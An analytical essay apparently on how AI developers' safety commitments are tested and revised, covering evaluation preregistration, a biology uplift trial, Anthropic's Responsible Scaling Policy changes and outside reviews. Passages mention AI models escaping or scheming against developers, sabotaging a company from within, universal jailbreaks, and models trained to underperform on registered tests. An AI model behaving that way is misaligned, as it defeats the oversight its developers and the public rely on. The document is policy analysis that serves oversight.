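A developer can also lower a model's score by giving it few attempts, no tools and a prompt that nobody has tried to improve. An outsider can check a high score by repeating the test, but to show that a score is too low, they have to find a better way of using the model, which takes skill, time and access.

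Fixing the threshold in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, prevents the developer from changing it after seeing the score. It helps much less if the developer can still choose how much effort to put into the test.

A threshold also stops being useful once models easily exceed it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, leading models outperformed experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. A developer whose model passes such a test can accept that the model has crossed the threshold, or argue that written answers are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. The second position may well be correct, but it replaces a score with the developer's judgement, and Hong and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how much help to a novice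 would count as meaningful. The developer might not have raised the same doubts about the test if the model had failed it.

### A preregistered trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the steps, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

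The trial was preregistered, and the researchers kept the planned main outcome. They registered the study before participants began and a detailed statistical plan later, after the start but before they learned which results came from which group. They also made several changes:

| Change | When they made it |
|---|---|
| Added an easier milestone for measuring liquids, so that more people could move on to later tasks | Day 2 |
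| Cut the amount of DNA required for a cloning milestone from 5 to 1 microgram | Before anyone submitted a sample |
| Gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | During the trial, as the companies released them |
| Lowered the threshold for successful virus production by 80% | After the trial, before unblinding |
| Replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers | Before unblinding |
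| Added an analysis that pooled all five tasks | Afterwards, labelled as unplanned |

The researchers lowered the success threshold after the trial, which would normally be alarming. They explained that they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original level. They also didn't know which group the change would help, so they could not have chosen it to get a particular result.

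The plan affected how the results read. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. The pooled analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone could have reported these results selectively, leading with the cell result to warn about AI or mentioning only the primary outcome to reassure. Hong and colleagues reported all of them and identified which was primary.

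However, the trial was not a strong test of safety, even though it was preregistered. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A plan for a safety test should state how large an effect the test must be able to rule out. Otherwise a developer could run a small trial, find no significant difference and present the result as reassuring.

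### What a plan for an AI evaluation would fix

Preregistration came late to AI research. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on language processing and found only four that mentioned it. They wrote questions about hypotheses, data, settings and analysis for researchers to answer in advance, and allowed later changes as long as researchers declared them.

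Hofman and colleagues later designed a two-stage form. Researchers define the problem, the data and the measure of success before they train a model, then record the finished model and any changes to their earlier answers before they test it. Six doctoral students tried the form. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the registered method. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading if they didn't report doing so. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but their answers suggest that filling in a form doesn't ensure that people understand why the test data should be used only once.

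Vaccaro's template is more suited to current AI systems. Combined with what a safety decision requires, it suggests that a developer should record:

- the exact version of the model and the full text of the prompts
- the tools, settings, computing budget and number of attempts
- how refusals and empty answers count
- who grades the answers, including the version of any AI grader
- which score triggers which safeguard
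- which results the developer will publish, and by when
- how many prompts and models it tried before registering.

The last item matters because a developer can choose a favorable setup before making the commitment. It can try fifteen prompts, register the one that gave the lowest score, and then follow the plan perfectly. Testing several prompts is a normal part of designing an experiment, so Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose these earlier tests instead of forbidding them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI tests, includes an item on whether there was a public plan even before anyone built the test.

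Some recent studies have followed such plans closely. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its full specification before collecting data, and its software stopped if a company's server returned a different model version from the registered one. But the researchers could not control how random every model's answers were, because some companies don't let users change that setting.

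*IatroBench* (2026), a test of what AI models leave out of medical answers, shows why it is useful to list departures from a registered plan. The researchers added a system prompt, a general instruction to the model, although the plan ruled one out. They also gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a bad score instead of excluding them as planned. Under the registered analysis, five of the six models showed the predicted problem and GPT-5.2 narrowly did not. The paper sets each planned test beside the one the researchers ran, so a reader can see which conclusion depends on the scoring change.

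Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that the loopholes in trial registration, such as registering several plans or a finished study, exist here too. Registration services also let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it. A private plan can prove when somebody made a prediction, but unlike a public trial register, it doesn't reveal that a study has gone unreported. Dangerous-capability tests create a temptation to hide high scores, so the plan would need to be public or held by an outside body from the start.

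### When models change faster than plans

The main objection to fixed plans is that AI models change within months. By the time researchers finish a careful study, the model may be obsolete, and a test that was difficult when they registered it may be trivial. There is also a scientific objection. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data.

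*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a protocol that uses the rapid release of new models as a safeguard. Researchers develop a method on existing models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that a company releases. They can't adjust the method to suit that model's answers because the model doesn't exist when they register.

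Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. One asked models to find AI-written texts among scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was none. The other asked which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also preregistered a test of the protocol. On the first model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, six of seven false findings disappeared.

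The figure for the diaries partly reflects a low threshold. A result counted as a false finding if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases, which coin flips would do about 31% of the time. Such a result would therefore fail to repeat about 69% of the time even if the prompt had no effect. The protocol is still meant to remove lucky results, but about a quarter of the false findings passed it on both tasks.

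Registering test questions in advance would also protect less well against a developer than against an outside researcher. The researcher has no influence over the next model, but the developer builds it and could train it on the registered questions, or train it to do badly on them. To prevent this, someone else would have to keep the questions secret from the developer.

A developer that registers a test in advance can still add new ones later. It can run the registered test on each new model, so that the results remain comparable, and label the added tests as chosen later. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they gave participants newly released models during the trial. Their result describes the help available from leading models over that summer, and can't isolate the effect of GPT-5, which was released more than halfway through.

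Labeling an added test does not make it unbiased, and the risk of bias is greatest when the result is the one the developer wanted. One way to limit this risk would be to let a new test trigger extra safeguards immediately, but to count it as evidence that a model is safe only after the developer has registered it for the next model.

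## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, says in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish such a framework. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and lists the changes in each new one, so outsiders can follow a promise from version to version, which they could rarely do with executives' trading plans.

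Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its 2023 models needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, which adds stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

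The table tracks three promises: to pause if safeguards lag behind a model's abilities, to define the next level in advance, and to meet a stated security standard.

| Version | Pausing if safeguards lag | Defining the next level in advance | Security standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Tests for the next level ready by the time Anthropic develops models at the current one | Protection against theft and, in principle, against a model escaping |
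| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept | No change announced | Theft only, with a clearer list of the attackers ASL-3 must stop |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | Dropped | No change announced |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | No new promise | ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only under certain conditions on competitors | No fixed list of safeguards for future levels | ASL-3 remains the minimum, and stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry |
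| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

### From fixed tests to judgement

In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests could not establish the required safety margin, a sixfold scale-up between the current model and the danger level.

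The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more serious because without them a model looks less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the tests were unlikely to have understated its models' abilities by much.

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, relaxed the rules on all four points. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the interval between full rounds of testing went from three months to six, and general requirements replaced the sixfold margin and a fixed computing budget for tests. Anthropic also stopped using tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

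The same version, from October 2024, removed an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would automatically have needed them. Under the new policy, this ability only prompted further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it first envisaged did not require ASL-3. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical comparison of the two versions, objects that the new policy covered only the security of model weights and hardly mentioned models that might escape or scheme against their developers.

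Most of these changes look like honest revisions. Anthropic disclosed its lapses and, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, presented the new version as the product of a year's experience. But it also abandoned fixed tests, and without one, an outsider can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the standard of argument had dropped. Anthropic could have kept running the original tests alongside the better ones.

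### Dropping the deadline for the next level

Anthropic had promised to work out how to recognise an ASL-4 model before it had an ASL-3 model to sell, so that it would not have to decide under pressure. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic said in the changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so having to define the whole next level would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automating AI research into two. Anthropic had therefore defined part of what would come after ASL-3, but it no longer had a deadline for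 the tests.

The objection about discrete levels is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the deadline. The company could have promised to have a test ready for each individual threshold before any model came near it.

In the public history, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new thresholds and the new promise to reconsider them, but not the promise it dropped. Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped the promise only in the changelog inside the policy document. Zhu found that change notes across the industry were more likely to leave out weakened commitments than strengthened ones.

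### The security change eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in the standard that describes which thieves its ASL-3 security must be able to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees controlled by a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders working for themselves or anyone else. ASL-3 security still had to stop outside criminals and employees without special access.

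Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote" in the public history and referred readers to the changelog. The changelog justifies the change separately for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. Biological and chemical weapons become a serious risk when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for everybody, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, the danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing a model.

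The argument about weapons is weaker than it first appears, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic couldn't fix this afterwards, as it could a jailbreak. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, and the changelog doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the launch. He welcomed the new safeguards but objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard at the last minute to meet it. He pointed out that the exclusion covered anyone with access to the systems that process model weights, who could be a large share of the staff.

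Anthropic's explanation would have applied equally well six months earlier or later, so it doesn't explain the timing. The company knew by mid-May which model it was about to release and how good its security was. If its security already met the old standard, the change made no difference to the launch. If not, the amendment allowed Anthropic to release on time a model that its policy would otherwise have held back. It isn't clear from the changelog which was the case. Under the 2022 rule on trading plans, an executive who changed the terms eight days before a sale would have had to restart the waiting period.

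### Version 3.0 and the end of the general pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

The largest gap between the two lists concerns models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed hackers nor the developer's own employees could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require about the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, and controls that even the chief executive couldn't bypass. The recommendation covers the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic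 excluded from ASL-3 in 2025, but it is not a commitment. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks.

Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade itself on these goals and "strive to avoid" lowering one simply because it can't reach it. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether their benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues that its models add little to the risk other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially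 disinterested trustees, must both approve the report.

Anthropic must have an outside expert review a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive an almost complete version of the report and publish their comments. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it largely controls when the review becomes compulsory.

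An appendix preserves a duty to delay in limited circumstances.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay if necessary |
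| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Anthropic still promises to delay when it is well ahead or when its competitors bear similar burdens, which is when delay harms it least. Version 3.0 removed the promise where keeping it would harm Anthropic more, which is where the right to abandon it is most valuable.

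### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argued that one careful company can't keep the world safe by pausing development. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

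In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result persuaded few of them. Meanwhile, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

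The third reason was that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company to achieve. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 leniently, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

The ambiguity of the test results is a better reason to change the tests than to drop the pause. Anthropic says that it added the safeguards even when results were uncertain, and that it found ASL-3 feasible at a reasonable cost. The old rule had therefore worked inside the company despite unclear evidence. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause that other developers ignored could delay Anthropic's models without making anyone safer.

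The timing is less suspicious than in May 2025, since Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels whose requirements it thought it might be unable to meet. But it was already close to one threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but that ruling out that ability had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Version 3.0 no longer contains that threshold. Dropping it spared Anthropic little work, because the company had already begun writing the sabotage risk reports that crossing it would have required.

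### Whether an honest retreat is better than an unreliable promise

GovAI cautiously supports version 3.0. It values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for making Anthropic's decisions more transparent, and concludes that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it won't follow. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep under commercial pressure does harm if governments rely on it instead of passing a law.

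GovAI also sees two weaknesses. The new documents still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting, and other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI's verdict therefore depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how competitors respond.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical of Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his October reading of the documents for the company's planned public share sale, he argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

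This criticism challenges the central argument for version 3.0. Anthropic says that it can't stop because its competitors won't, but its competitors can say the same about Anthropic. If every developer will hold back only if the others do, none of them has to move first, and each can truthfully cite the race as its reason. Anthropic also contributes to the race, since its success gives other companies a reason to hurry.

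Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust would restrain the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust generally elects a majority of the directors. But Mowshowitz says that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right, the approvals that version 3.0 requires from the trust are weaker safeguards than they appear.

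The disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. If it would have abandoned the pause as soon as it became expensive, GovAI is right that admitting this loses nothing. But even a promise that would eventually have failed can be useful in the meantime. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who helped develop the original idea in 2023, says a main purpose of such policies was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they couldn't train the next model without them. Anthropic says its own policy had this effect on its work on ASL-3 protections. A public goal in the Roadmap still puts some pressure on staff, but missing it doesn't stop a launch.

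### Moving the threshold for automated research

Under version 3.0, reaching one particular capability threshold would make a model "highly capable", which triggers compulsory outside review and the remaining duties to delay. Anthropic changed the definition of that threshold twice in the next five months.

| Version | When AI has dramatically accelerated research |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
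| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and continuing the trend could bring further acceleration |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The rate is also twice the fastest extended rate observed before AI contributed significantly, and further acceleration seems likely |

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require that automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling. They add that AI can also reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

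Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple, multiplying its effective resources by 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying those resources by 9 × 9 = 81. Making researchers twice as productive would not usually achieve this, because research results don't grow in proportion to the work put in.

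Anthropic said on its website that version 3.1 did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it described the revisions as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The original wording could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or overall progress, and Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to meet.

Version 3.4 raised the threshold further. Suppose Anthropic's best sustained rate of progress before AI helped was 10 units a year. Research has since become harder, so people alone would now achieve only 5, and AI brings the total back to 10. Progress is then twice what people would achieve alone, but no faster than the earlier best. This could have counted as dramatic acceleration under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4.

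Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. If overall progress is steady, there may be little reason to expect it to speed up. This is a good reason for the change, and the company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the change took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic took stock of its models for its next Risk Report, at a time when the company was close to the threshold.

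Not all the 2026 amendments loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so Anthropic no longer decides alone when a review takes place. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. It also reduced the group entitled to read the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share across a growing company. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version omits too much, and the change leaves fewer of them.

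The biological-weapons threshold became easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From version 3.3 onwards, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help. Whether this weakened the policy depends on which kind of model is developed first, so counting weaker and stronger clauses would be misleading here.

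### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July and listed the new research threshold among the changes to the policy. METR then reviewed two parts of the report.

The October review concerned the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic had shown that its training or monitoring worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers relied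 only on the internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its evidence against other records.

METR had much more access for its November review, which focused on the automation threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

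The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

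The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was. In the terms used for trading plans, this is control of the surrounding information. It made the company look further from the threshold than its own figures implied, without changing or breaking the rule.

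According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another article by Mowshowitz (2026), METR also estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up.

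That is a legitimate concern, especially if faster AI development is itself the danger. But the public still has METR's conclusion without the means to check it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the complete version.

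### The threshold statement in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the documents for its initial public offering. It proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant paragraph.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on the behaviour of its current models.

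In a safety report published a day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The report and the filing can both be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. Including expected acceleration is useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for clear results would respond too late.

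The November statement is some evidence that Anthropic applies its policy honestly. Anthropic could have pointed to Mythos 5.2 and waited for more data, but it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. However, investors might have welcomed faster research at the time, and misleading them could have led to lawsuits. The declaration also committed Anthropic to less than it would have before February 2026, when the policy required the company to stop if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 instead requires it to carry out its plans and report on them.

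It isn't clear which duties now apply. Reports on highly capable models must have outside review, but Anthropic based its decision on models it hasn't yet named. The duty to delay also depends on Anthropic having a clear lead over competitors or strong evidence that they are all careful. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the company said only that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Outsiders can't check a decision based on forecasts they haven't seen, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the evidence it was not free to describe.

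### Telling honest revisions from convenient ones

Outsiders lack the facts needed to judge whether Anthropic would have made the same changes if the news had been different. But most of these facts are specific, and someone with access to the company's records could check them.

| Change | Best classification | What would suggest an honest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests replaced, October 2024 | Amendment, probably honest | The old tests, run alongside the new ones, lead to the same decisions |
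| Deadline for the next level dropped, March 2025 | Cancellation | Staff proposed this before they knew that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 |
| Sophisticated insiders excluded, May 2025 | Amendment with selective timing | Security on 22 May also met the old standard |
| General pause dropped, February 2026 | Cancellation, made openly | No model in development was likely to need safeguards that Anthropic lacked |
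| Research threshold raised, July 2026 | Amendment, with timing that needs explaining | The July models also fell short of the threshold in version 3.1 |
| Threshold declared met, November 2026 | Application of the policy, with the timing unexplained | Anthropic declared it soon after its forecasts first reached a doubling |

The February cancellation fails the test of different news, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. Its stated reasons for dropping the pause would have disappeared if competitors had adopted strong safeguards and governments had passed strict laws. But Anthropic announced the change prominently and explained what it was giving up, so it didn't try to keep the credit for the promise it was escaping. The May 2025 amendment was much smaller but is harder to defend, because Anthropic made it shortly before the promise would have applied and described it as a minor change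 to a footnote.

Dated internal drafts would be the most useful evidence for the earlier changes. If Anthropic's security team had proposed the insider exclusion in January 2025, before anyone knew how Opus 4 would perform, the publication date would look like a coincidence. If the first draft came after a check that found the company short of the old standard, the amendment would look much more like the executive's rewrite of her plan after she heard the trial results. For the July threshold, METR or another reviewer with access to the private figures could apply both definitions to the same models and publish whether the answer changes, without revealing the figures.

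## Promises by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI: exit clauses, missed dates and one release held back

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, made a set of safety promises. The British government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and later added more companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the companies also promised to define thresholds for "intolerable" risks and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them.

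The deadline was the only part that outsiders could easily check. Each company set its own thresholds, and the commitments did not define what counts as deploying a model, how soon a company must publish its test results, or who decides whether it has complied. Even the deadline had a limited effect, since METR compared twelve frameworks ten months after it passed, and more than twelve companies had signed.

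An earlier promise, made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, had no date. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British testing institute this access by late April 2024.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no deadlines. This makes it weaker in that respect than the Seoul commitments, which let people see who was late. OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Google did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but did not agree on common limits on risk.

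### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It called the text a draft, limited it to future models that it had not yet begun to develop, and promised a revised version within three months. On 13 May, TechCrunch reported that the deadline had passed without one, which the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, had pointed out. xAI published the final text on 20 August, 102 days late. In the meantime it had launched Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

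The delay alone is weak evidence of gaming, since the policy may have taken longer to write than xAI expected. The draft's limited scope is more important. It did not apply to Grok 3, which xAI launched a week later and must already have been developing. xAI could say it had published a framework by the Seoul deadline, even though the framework did not cover its next product.

The deadline was still useful because it was specific enough for a small outside group to notice the breach within days. xAI received some bad publicity but no other obvious penalty.

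### When a model counts as released

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether Google's promise to publish safety reports covered a model labelled "experimental". Google and other developers had made that promise to the White House in 2023, for significant new public releases. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public as "experimental". It published a short model card, which summarises a model's abilities and test results, on 16 April, and more detailed safety information later that month. It declared the model generally available on 17 June.

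Google told TechCrunch in early April that it had not yet published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that a company still has a duty to report on the safety of a model the public can use, even if it calls the model experimental.

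Both sides agreed on the dates. They disagreed about which of them started the clock.

| Event that starts the duty to report | Date in 2025 | Timing of the 16 April model card |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use the model | 25 March | 22 days late |
| Google declares the model generally available | 17 June | 62 days early |

Google's position has some merit, because developers learn about a model's faults from early users, and a report written before that stage may soon be out of date. Few people would have called the early release public if it had been limited to a few hundred testers who had agreed to conditions. But Google opened the experimental version to users of its free app within a week. The danger from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it, not on whether it is labelled experimental.

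Because Google could call a model experimental for as long as it liked, it could also decide when its duty to report began, much as an executive under the original trading-plan rule could decide when to adopt a plan. A better definition would tie the duty to an event that outsiders can observe, such as the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model without signing a testing agreement.

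### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. The promise could mean very different amounts of computing power, even though it sounds precise.

If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it could have kept the promise by giving the researchers 20,000 chips for the whole four years. It could also have started with none and increased the number steadily to 20,000 by the end, which would provide half as much computing in total. The promise covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so the researchers' share would shrink as the company grew, to 2% if OpenAI had a million chips by 2027.

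In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. His sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

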